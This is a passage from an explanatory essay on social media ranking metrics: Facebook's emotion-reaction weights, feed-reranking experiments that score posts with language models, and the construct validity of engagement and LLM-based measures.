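| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
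| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first revision | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "love" and "sad" 2 |

By 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation and on low-quality news. Staff proposed different weights for different emotions, but the company held off. A serious argument for caution was that anger is an ordinary human emotion and, as one employee pointed out, angry posts may be essential to protests against a corrupt regime. But equal weights are also a value judgement, because they treat an angry reaction as worth as much as a love reaction.

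Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their posts, whether from friends or strangers. This was direct evidence of what the reaction meant to the people who received it, and Facebook could have collected it in 2017. Concern about public perception also influenced the final weight. In July 2020, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

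Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the phrase "five points for anger" in the Washington Post's headline made a rule about all five new reactions sound like a preference for anger. The figures support the objection. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At the original weights, "angry" would have contributed less than 2 per cent of the points from these three reactions. Its influence must have been concentrated on the fairly small number of posts that made people angry, many of them political.

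When Facebook set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same. The company changed other weights at about the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, so those changes may have contributed to the improvement. Another note in Gizmodo's collection describes a plan to exclude engagement bait, bullying and spammy comments from MSI, which implies that the metric had been counting bullying as meaningful interaction.

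### How much the formula caused

Facebook's tests give fairly good evidence that the weights affected what people saw. If lowering a term's weight in the ranker reduces false content, the term had been helping to spread it. Journalists reported these internal findings without sample sizes or margins of error, but the company had little reason to exaggerate findings that embarrassed it.

The formula's effect on publishers and parties is harder to establish, because Facebook changed the feed for everyone and left no group on the old ranking for comparison. A study described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* used Twitter as the comparison instead. By the autumn of 2018, engagement with local Republican parties' pages had risen significantly on Facebook but not on Twitter, which makes a purely national cause, such as the midterm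 elections, less likely. But Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said that they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. Higher engagement with a party's posts also does not show that the posts became more hostile.

Facebook's researchers had claimed only that the ranking rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties were responding to it, but the company's public replies mostly addressed the larger claim that Facebook causes division. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before social media. Dani Lever, another spokesperson, added that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook was popular, which it isn't. Both points are reasonable replies to the larger claim. Lars Backstrom,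 a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding the researchers' point when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. Facebook also maintained, in a statement reported in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative. That may be true, but it doesn't show that MSI measured such engagement.

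*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 American election that tested whether reshares change what readers think. The researchers removed all reshared content from the feeds of a random group of consenting users. The experiment ran from late September to late December, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* People without reshares were not significantly less polarised than the control group, either in their feelings about the parties or in their views on issues. The researchers also detected no difference in trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election or support for political violence.

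This counts against the simplest account, that reshared outrage makes its readers more extreme within a few months. It is much less informative about the 2018 change. By the time the experiment began, Facebook had already removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts and was setting the angry reaction's weight to zero, so the control group did not have the feed that Peretti complained about. The experiment also removed reshares for only some readers, while publishers and parties kept posting for everyone else. If Polish parties had become more negative because attacks spread further, they would have had no reason to stop, and participants would still have heard about those attacks from friends, newspapers and television.

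A newer experiment on live Facebook and Instagram feeds also found no measurable change in beliefs after researchers removed untrustworthy content, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Most users rarely saw such content to begin with. These results make large, quick effects on individual readers less plausible. But the Spanish parties had complained about the rewards for people who write posts, and neither experiment changed those rewards.

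## Classifiers and language models that score content for a value

Facebook's formula gave a six-word threat the same score as a six-word condolence between the same two people. Designers who want to avoid this can examine the content itself, a third source of evidence besides behaviour and survey answers. They can score a post before anyone has reacted to it.

### Classifiers trained on people's labels

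Until recently, scoring content usually meant training a classifier. People label thousands of examples, and a model learns which words and phrases go with each label, then estimates how likely a new post is to deserve the label. For Facebook's 2016 clickbait classifier, staff marked headlines that withheld essential information or exaggerated the story. The model identified phrases common in those headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does. A year later the company began to treat the two faults separately. A headline such as "You'll never guess who resigned" withholds the main fact without exaggerating anything. Clickbait suits this method fairly well because two people who have read the article can usually agree on whether the headline left out the main point.

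Toxicity depends more on the reader. Many sites moderate comments with Perspective, the best-known toxicity classifier, which is made by Google's Jigsaw unit. Its score is the predicted share of readers who would find a post toxic, so 0.8 means 80 per cent, as Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) explain in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*.

A toxicity score can identify content to reduce, but not content to promote. Jigsaw later added classifiers for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, trained on people's ratings of 11,973 online comments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* had planned to use the nuance score, but dropped it because it mostly measured comment length. It also dropped the profanity score because that flagged too many constructive comments.

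In March 2018 Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the company wanted to measure the health of public conversation. He pointed to four indicators from Cortico, a non-profit with links to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: shared attention (whether people are talking about the same subjects), shared reality (whether they are using the same facts), variety (whether they encounter different opinions) and receptivity (whether they are open and civil towards those opinions).

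Variety is a property of the whole set of tweets that a person sees, so labellers cannot judge it from a single tweet, as they can civility. Shared attention requires an even larger set because it depends on what everybody else is discussing. The four indicators are therefore much harder to turn into a ranking score than clickbait or toxicity. None of the four appears in the ranking formula that X published in 2026.

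### From a survey scale to a score

A trained classifier needs new labeled examples for each new value. A large language model can instead score content from written instructions. Much of the material for those instructions already exists, because social scientists have spent decades defining constructs such as trust and prejudice and testing survey questions that measure them.

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, using anti-democratic attitudes as their example. Political scientists had measured these attitudes with eight variables, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The method has five steps:

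1. Take the definition and survey questions for each variable. One common question about violence asks how far people feel it is justified for their own party to use violence in advancing its political goals.
2. Rewrite each question so that it asks about a text. The survey asks for the respondent's own opinion, while the instruction might ask how strongly a post promotes the view that such violence is justified.
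3. Give the model the instruction, the definition and a range of possible ratings.
4. Compare the model's ratings with those of people who have rated the same posts by hand.
5. Add up the ratings for each post and use the total in ranking.

The instruction in the second step has to distinguish text that promotes violence from text that only mentions it, for example when a journalist quotes a threat or a politician condemns it.

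If the model rates each of the eight variables from 1 (absent) to 3 (strong), totals range from 8 to 24. A post that hints at where election officials live would get 3 for violence, 3 for animosity, 2 for distrust and 1 for each of the other five variables, for a total of 13. A post that calls a senator a traitor for voting with the other party would get 3 for opposition to cooperation, 2 for animosity and 1 for each of the other six, for a total of 11. A post that reports a county's vote count would get 1 for every variable, for a total of 8.

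If the platform ranks by this total alone, the vote count comes first and the threat last. In practice, it would probably subtract a penalty from its existing ranking scores. If those scores are 1.2 for the threat, 0.9 for the insult and 0.5 for the vote count, a penalty of 0.1 for each point of the total above 8 gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which leaves the order unchanged. A penalty of 0.2 gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which reverses it.

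Jia and colleagues first tested the idea with manual ratings on 1,380 American partisans, who read a simulated feed. Moving anti-democratic posts down reduced partisan animosity by about 0.25 standard deviations. The effect was the same size in a further 558 people whose feeds used ratings from a language model, and the researchers found no measurable loss of engagement. These effects are fairly large for a change in ranking, but participants answered questions soon after reading a feed the researchers had assembled. People using their own accounts see posts from friends and accounts they chose, and they also hear about politics elsewhere.

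### A field experiment on X

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to real feeds in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science*. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model scored the posts for anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity, and the extension moved high-scoring posts down for some users and up for others. Control groups saw their feeds in the usual order.

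After ten days, the researchers asked how people felt about the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer such posts made people about two degrees warmer, and seeing more made them about two degrees colder. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* estimates that affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, has grown by 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so two degrees would equal more than three years of growth.

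The experiment is good evidence that the posts affected readers, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random and the effect appeared in both directions. Participants also kept using their own accounts. But ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts or how people would respond once they were used to the change.

### Ranking by nineteen values

Scoring content for partisan animosity addresses only one value. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) wanted a set broad enough to cover most of what people care about, so they chose psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic human values, which include caring, tradition, achievement and hedonism. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

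The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o the definitions of all 19 values, two examples they had scored by hand, and a post with its images and links. The model rated how strongly the post expressed each value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6. On 4,562 posts, the model's ratings were on average slightly closer to the consensus of human raters than an individual rater's were, though this does not settle whether such ratings are valid.

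Each user then has a weight between −1 and 1 for every value, and a post's score is again a weighted sum. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, wealth a weight of −0.5, and every other value 0. A post about a nurse's fundraiser, with 5 for caring and 2 for wealth, scores 4. A post showing off a yacht, with 6 for wealth and 6 for hedonism, scores −3. A cat video that expresses neither caring nor wealth scores 0 and ranks between the two. Posts with equal scores stay in the order X gave them.

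In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds built from their own X accounts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and tried to identify the one ranked by value. They succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Caring was easy to recognise (90 per cent), but people did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting others). In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time if they had changed one value and 62 per cent if they had changed more than one.

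The researchers also examined which values appeared in the feeds X's own ranking produced. They added up the ratings in each feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. Hedonism (8.9) and stimulation (7.1), which covers novelty and excitement, scored highest. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.1, compared with 1.6 for those with a social focus.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as evidence that optimising for engagement favours individualistic values. The figures fit that claim but do not establish it, because the researchers did not compare them with the values in what people post overall. If most posts on X are jokes and holiday photographs, a chronological feed would also be full of hedonism. GPT-4o was also slightly further from the consensus than individual raters were on three values, including hedonism and stimulation.

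For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the researchers compared X's ranking of posts with a ranking based on each person's chosen values. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.06, so if there were no ties, about 53 per cent of pairs of posts would be in the same order in both rankings. The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

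This conclusion is too strong, because X's algorithm had already selected every post in the comparison from a much larger number for the "For You" feed. That selection may have reflected users' values even if the order of the posts did not. A random shuffle would also have produced a tau of about zero, so the figure is evidence only that the value ranking differed from X's, not that it was better. The recognition tests are more informative, because in a further check people could also tell their value-based feed from a shuffled one.

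As a side effect, all 19 values became more prominent in the new feeds, because ranking by values favours posts that express any values over posts that express none. The increase was largest for values concerned with other people's welfare. Each participant took part in a single session, so neither experiment examined whether anybody became more caring, or enjoyed the feed more over time.

### Five rankers on three platforms

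*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* compared five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit over a longer period, from September 2024 to February 2025. The organisers chose three through a competition and added two of their own, which used Perspective. A browser extension sent the first 50 or so posts to a server and displayed the altered feed.

More than 250,000 people began the screening survey and about 17,000 installed the extension, but many soon removed it. The sample consists of the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January, although the researchers found no sign that people with altered feeds were more likely to drop out. By then, participants had used the altered feeds for about three to four months, depending on when their ranker started.

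The rankers worked as follows:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments with high scores for six qualities, including compassion, respect and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also subtracted scores for insults, threats, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that GPT-4o judged ideologically surprising, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
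- Diverse Approval replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are measured in standard deviations, and time in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

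| Ranker | Polarisation | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
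| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Taken together, the rankers reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combined the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from roughly 40. That change is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere between zero and 3 degrees.

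The researchers describe 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 measures feelings about the other party, while the 1.5 measures the gap between feelings about the two parties. That gap can also shrink because people cool towards their own party. In this experiment, the point estimates suggest that about half of the change came from warmer feelings towards the other party and half from cooler feelings towards people's own, though neither half was significant by itself. A designer who wanted people to think better of the other party would be less pleased if part of the change came from cooler feelings towards their own.

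The fall in polarisation is also less certain than it first appears. The researchers had preregistered ten main outcomes, and with ten tests there is a fair chance that one will reach the 5 per cent level by luck. After the strictest correction for this, the decline in reported experience, of 0.038 standard deviations, would remain statistically significant, but the fall in polarisation would not. Still, all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and earlier experiments had found similar effects.

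The experience index is based on whether people said they had learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with others, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The paper's abstract reports more negative experiences, but a lower score could also mean fewer good ones. Most of the decline in the score came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. In its post announcing the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that the team tested too little with users, or that more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

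The paper reports overall changes in time spent of −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X, where participants averaged about three minutes a day on their computers. The increase on X matters to the researchers' argument because it suggests that a platform could reduce polarisation without losing business. But the overall figures are almost identical to those for the two Perspective rankers alone, so the other three seem to have contributed almost nothing to them. A plain average of the five rankers gives only +0.13 for X, and Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. It is safer to conclude that some value-based rankers increased use of X than that such rankers generally do.

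The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy towards the other party, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The estimated effect on well-being was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, which rules out all but small average effects.

A platform that adopted one of these rankers might see larger effects, for two plausible reasons that the experiment could not test. The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media. Like the experiment that removed reshares, it also left everyone else's feeds unchanged, so neither participants' friends nor politicians had a reason to post differently. Members of the team are now building open-source rankers for Bluesky and related apps.

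### What a post expresses and what it does to readers

A ranker can deliver the intended content without achieving the intended outcome. The Add News ranker was meant to increase people's knowledge of public affairs. It put reliable news in their feeds, but their scores on a test of five recent headlines did not improve. They did become slightly less polarised, which was not the ranker's main purpose. Perhaps they scrolled past the news, already knew it, or learned things the test did not cover.

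Most of the values in question concern people, but a content score describes only a text. A compassionate post makes a reader more compassionate only if she notices it, believes it is sincere and is still affected by it later. She may instead find it preachy. Uprank Bridging moved posts by about 15 places in a feed of 50. A platform that tracked only the average compassion score of its feeds would have counted this as a success, but it had no detectable effect on empathy.

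Political scientists check that a question about violence on an established survey scale measures the attitudes of the people who answer it. The same question, rewritten for a language model, measures what a post promotes. Piccardi and colleagues had to run an experiment to connect what posts promote to people's attitudes. Their result covers only partisan animosity, so it doesn't show that posts about caring make people care.

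Scores based only on content also miss context, such as whether "congratulations" comes from a sister or a stranger. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their scores, which ignore who wrote the post. A platform could give the model information about the relationship, but the score would then no longer be based on content alone.

Designers can instead try to select posts by their expected effect on readers. Burton and colleagues did this in an experiment on beliefs, using votes rather than content scores. About 500 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs, read three arguments on each topic and stated their beliefs again.

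The researchers compared five ways of choosing the three arguments. One chose them at random, and another ranked them by total votes. Personalised engagement ranking showed liberals the arguments other liberals had upvoted most, and did the same for conservatives. "Bridging" ranking chose the arguments whose upvotes were most evenly split between liberals and conservatives. "Intelligence-based" ranking, which was meant to make a group's beliefs more accurate, showed people arguments that the other camp had upvoted but their own had not.

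Personalised engagement ranking left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method, although they liked the posts it selected. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), a release about the final version of the study, reports only partial support for the two alternatives. Bridging sometimes increased consensus and intelligence-based ranking sometimes improved accuracy, but the effects varied greatly by topic.

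The design may explain some of that variation. There were only twelve arguments per topic, so everyone in the bridging group read the same three, and one persuasive argument could have decided the result. The bridging measure was also based on balance instead of approval, so an argument with three upvotes from each camp counted as being as balanced as one with a hundred from each. Researchers would need many more posts on each topic to separate the effect of a ranking method from the effect of particular posts.

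## How to tell whether a measure captures the value

A company can compute a comment count, a star rating or a compassion score for every post without knowing what the number measures. Psychologists faced this problem long before recommender systems existed, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They assess a measure's construct validity, which is how well the evidence supports the claim that it measures the intended concept.

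### Validity as a set of predictions

The term "construct validity" came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) with an imaginary test. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition.

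In the example, scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, so ambition is an unlikely explanation.

A construct's nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl call it, is the system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observations. The network for meaningful interaction might include the claims that friends have more meaningful interactions than strangers do and that people feel closer afterward. Each claim implies how a good measure would behave. If the measure behaves differently, either the measure or the claim may be wrong, and it usually takes repeated failures to tell which.

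A measure can capture a value partially, so estimating how much it captures is more informative than calling it "valid". Suppose, as Cronbach and Meehl do, that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity. Squaring the first correlation shows that at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the second suggests, tentatively, that at least 36 per cent does. Creativity then accounts for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variation.

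The psychologist Samuel Messick later treated validity as a single argument that draws on many kinds of evidence, including the consequences of using a test. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to machine learning, arguing that many of the harms people attribute to algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. One of their examples is COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but an arrest also depends on whom the police stop.

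Philosophers disagree about whether validity belongs to an instrument or to an interpretation of its scores. On the first view, an instrument is valid if the construct causes the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats the two views as complementary but uses the second. The second view suits platforms because they often have to use one number to support several claims. For example, a fall in comments is excellent evidence that people are commenting less, but much poorer evidence that their friendships are weakening.

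### Repeatable and wrong

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when someone repeats the measurement. People can easily mistake it for validity because a number that comes out the same every time looks trustworthy.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Britain's Universal Credit benefit system. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a one-month period, which started on the date they applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits. Repeating the calculation would give the same £2,000, even though the person earned only £1,000 a month.

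More data removes only some kinds of error. If a ruler's readings of a person's height are sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But people overstate their height on dating websites, and men do so more often and by more than women. Averaging a million such profiles would still give the wrong answer and would exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

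A count of comments is about as reliable as a measure can be, in the sense that anyone who recounts the log gets the same total. A user's count may still vary from week to week. Cronbach and Meehl say that whether such variation is a bad sign depends on the theory of the construct. It would be worrying if the count were meant to measure lasting friendship, but natural if it were meant to measure this week's interactions, which might include birthday greetings.

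### Testing a count of comments

Suppose a company wants to measure each user's meaningful interaction by counting the comments they write and receive in a week. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges. Most of these aspects suggest a test the company could run.

A measure has face validity if its results look plausible. The company could ask a few people to read the 100 conversations with the most comments and 100 with very few. If the most-commented conversations were mainly quarrels between strangers, the count would look like a poor measure. This evidence is weak, though, because a good measure can look odd. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness.

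A measure has content validity if it covers all the relevant parts of the construct. To check this, the company would need a sample of interactions that people themselves call meaningful, like the ones Litt and colleagues collected, and would see how many of them produced a comment. If most were visits and phone calls, a count of comments would miss them, however the company weighted it. In their work on Twitter notifications, Milli and colleagues conclude that a platform that records little besides clicks cannot measure value well, so designers should give users richer ways to respond.

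Convergent validity is agreement with an independent measure of the same construct. The company might ask 2,000 users every evening for a week which interactions had mattered to them, on or off the platform, and correlate their totals with their comment counts. A correlation near zero would count against the comments, unless the survey was too noisy to agree with anything. Random error puts a ceiling on the correlation:

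highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the count × reliability of the survey)

If the count has a reliability of 1 and the survey 0.49, even a perfect measure could not correlate above 0.70 with the survey.

### Comments or plain activity?

Suppose the correlation is 0.45, which most researchers would find encouraging. It could still arise simply because people who spend hours in the app have more of every kind of interaction, including comments and meaningful exchanges. A measure has discriminant validity if it can be distinguished from measures of other things. To check this, the company also needs data on time in the app, the most likely alternative explanation. The correlations in the table are invented.

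| | Survey of meaningful interaction | Time in the app | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | 0.50 | | |
| All comments | 0.45 | 0.90 | |
| Comments exchanged with close friends | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Both comment measures agree equally well with the survey. But the count of all comments is almost the same thing as time in the app, and time in the app agrees with the survey slightly better. A partial correlation estimates how well a measure would agree with the survey among people who spend equal time in the app:

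partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the measure's correlation with the survey, r₂ is its correlation with time, and r₃ is the correlation between time and the survey. For all comments, the numerator is 0.45 − 0.90 × 0.50, which is zero. For comments exchanged with close friends, the result is 0.30 ÷ √(0.91 × 0.75), or about 0.36. A company that looked only at the survey column would have had no reason to prefer the close-friends measure.

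Meaningful conversations may be what keep people in the app, in which case holding time constant removes part of what the count should measure. Even then, the count would give the company no information beyond how long people spend in the app.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on real text. The researchers took a public collection of comments that people had labelled for emotions and scored how likely each comment was to express gratitude. The score was fairly stable across eight versions that differed in details such as the underlying text model, with an agreement of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a comment's topic alone explained about 78 per cent of the variation in the score.

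Li and colleagues treat this as a warning that the score may be measuring topic. The figure is hard to interpret because they derived "topic" from the words in each comment, which presumably include "thanks". Gratitude is not separate from its vocabulary in the way that comments are separate from time. The score also added some information beyond topic, length and style. Those three features together ranked a grateful comment above another comment 96.6 per cent of the time, and adding the score raised this to 98.3 per cent.

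They also reviewed 17 influential papers that propose computational measures of social constructs. Eleven gave rigorous evidence of reliability, and one gave rigorous evidence of convergent validity. None gave rigorous evidence of discriminant validity, although eleven made partial or indirect attempts to show it.

### Later outcomes, motives and consequences

A measure has predictive validity if it is related to the outcomes that the construct should affect. The company could ask pairs of friends how close they feel, then ask them again three months later. If pairs who exchanged many comments had grown no closer than other pairs who started out equally close, that would count against using comments as a measure.

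Comparing groups provides another test. Cronbach and Meehl recall a scale of attitudes towards the church, whose makers checked it by comparing churchgoers with other people. Finding no difference would have been a serious problem, but a perfect split would also have been suspicious, because some people attend without much enthusiasm and others are enthusiastic but don't attend. Similarly, a measure of meaningful interaction should be higher between friends than between strangers on average, but not in every case.

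It also helps to find out why people do what the measure counts. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter model, a reply counted as strong evidence of value, but some people reply in anger. Interviews with people who had just replied could show how common this is. If a third of replies were written in anger, the company should stop treating replies as a sign of value, or at least take their wording into account.

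Consequential validity depends on what happens when people use the measure. The company would test this by ranking some users' feeds by the count. If those users complained more, left the platform or thought less of their feeds, as many Facebook users did in 2018, the company would have a reason to revise the measure.

Poor results from using a measure don't prove that the measure is bad. Milli and colleagues give the example of a mathematics test that sorts students into beginner and advanced classes. If the students learn no more than before, the test may be bad, or it may measure ability perfectly well while the classes are badly taught. A measure can also pass every other check and still produce poor results, because people change their behaviour once a ranker rewards high scores.

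### Language models as coders

A language model that labels comments as supportive or hostile is a measuring instrument too. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined how social scientists check such labels. They screened 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025, and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, in a total of 50 tasks.

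In 29 of the tasks, the researchers gave no definition beyond a word or short phrase. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was "offensive" without explaining what that meant. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks. For the 42 tasks with some validation, researchers mostly looked for convergent validity by comparing the model's labels with human labels or another accepted measure (39 tasks). Twenty-eight of the 42 had only one kind of evidence.

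Even the comparisons sometimes used little data. One used human labels for 50 of 68,000 posts. If 2 per cent of posts belong to the category of interest, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of them.

A model and human raters can also agree for the wrong reasons. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) collects examples from other researchers. Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human raters to judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates, and compared their ratings with whether the daters exchanged contact details. The model's ratings correlated between 0.21 and 0.35 with the humans' ratings, but both sets correlated only about 0.12 with the outcome. Both the model and the humans took negative words as a sign of rejection, though in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

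In another of Pita's examples, Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes that trained sociologists had developed. For ten of the codes, the errors depended on who was speaking. Errors in the code for low educational ambition differed so much between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, that a researcher could have reported differences that were not in the interviews. A conventional model trained on the sociologists' codes made biased errors on only one of the 19 codes.

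Agreement with human coders is convergent evidence of validity if the coders have learned a definition and apply it well, so Pita goes too far in concluding that it is evidence only of reliability. The refugee study found the bias by comparing the models with people, and the best model's overall agreement (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect) was poor enough to make a careful researcher cautious. However, agreement cannot reveal mistakes that the coders and the model share, as in the speed-dating study.

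Pita's remedy is to split a construct into parts, have the model quote the passage that supports each part, and combine the parts by a stated rule. A supportive comment, for example, might have to refer to someone's trouble, offer comfort or help, and not be sarcastic. A researcher could then see which part had gone wrong. But the text may not show whether the comment helped, because that depends on the person who received it.

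Two models can also be similarly accurate and still measure differently. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two simple models to infer temperature from different but overlapping sets of air-quality sensors, then tested them on data from a later period. The models had similar average errors and similarly accurate uncertainty estimates, and were equally robust to noise. But the gap between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature.

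Suppose one model reads one degree too high on cold days and one degree too low on hot days, and another does the reverse. Their average errors are the same size. But if the true difference between a cold day and a hot day is 20 degrees, the first model gives a difference of 18 degrees and the second gives 22.

Žliobaitė argues that when acceptable models disagree like this, the measurement is not well defined. This seems too strong for temperature, because a thermometer can show where each model errs. No comparable instrument exists for meaningful interaction. A company that replaced one classifier with another, equally accurate one could report a rise in meaningful interaction when nobody had behaved differently.

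In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) call a majority vote among several language models weak evidence in such cases, because the leading models learn from overlapping data and tend to make the same mistakes. Results also depend on how the prompts are worded. They cite a study by Baumann and colleagues, who repeated labelling tasks from 21 published studies and could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant with a handful of rephrased prompts.

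Dell and Rambachan recommend that researchers write down explicit criteria, apply them by hand to a random sample and use the results to correct the model's estimates. Suppose a model labels 30 per cent of a million comments as supportive. In a random sample of 1,000, it also labels 30 per cent as supportive, but trained readers label only 22 per cent. Subtracting the 8-point difference gives an overall estimate of 22 per cent, with some sampling error. The method works however biased the model is, so it is useful for tracking a metric. It is less useful for ranking, because it corrects the average without showing which of the model's labels are wrong.

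### When people do not share the concept

All this seems to assume that people agree on what the construct is, a difficulty Cronbach and Meehl recognized. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test does not measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Unless users of a construct accept much the same network, Cronbach and Meehl write, "public validation is impossible".

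Meaningful interaction has this problem. A high score for the quarrel between strangers would be a mistake by Hall's definition, but perhaps not by Litt and colleagues' definition.

Jacobs and Wallach reply that people can still test a measure against one stated understanding of a contested construct. They argue that many of the long-running disputes over rival fairness formulas were really about what fairness is, and that researchers should conduct them openly as arguments about values instead of hiding them in mathematics. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) similarly treats choosing a definition as a separate step, as Adcock and Collier do. Dell and Rambachan add that explicit criteria, even imperfect ones, give critics something definite to dispute and improve.

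This reply works, but it narrows what validation can show. A company can claim only that its metric captures meaningful interaction as Hall defines it. A user who rejects that definition learns little about whether the metric captures what she cares about. She would have to validate the measure herself, as Cronbach and Meehl say of anyone who rejects a test author's theory.

### When statistics replace the concept

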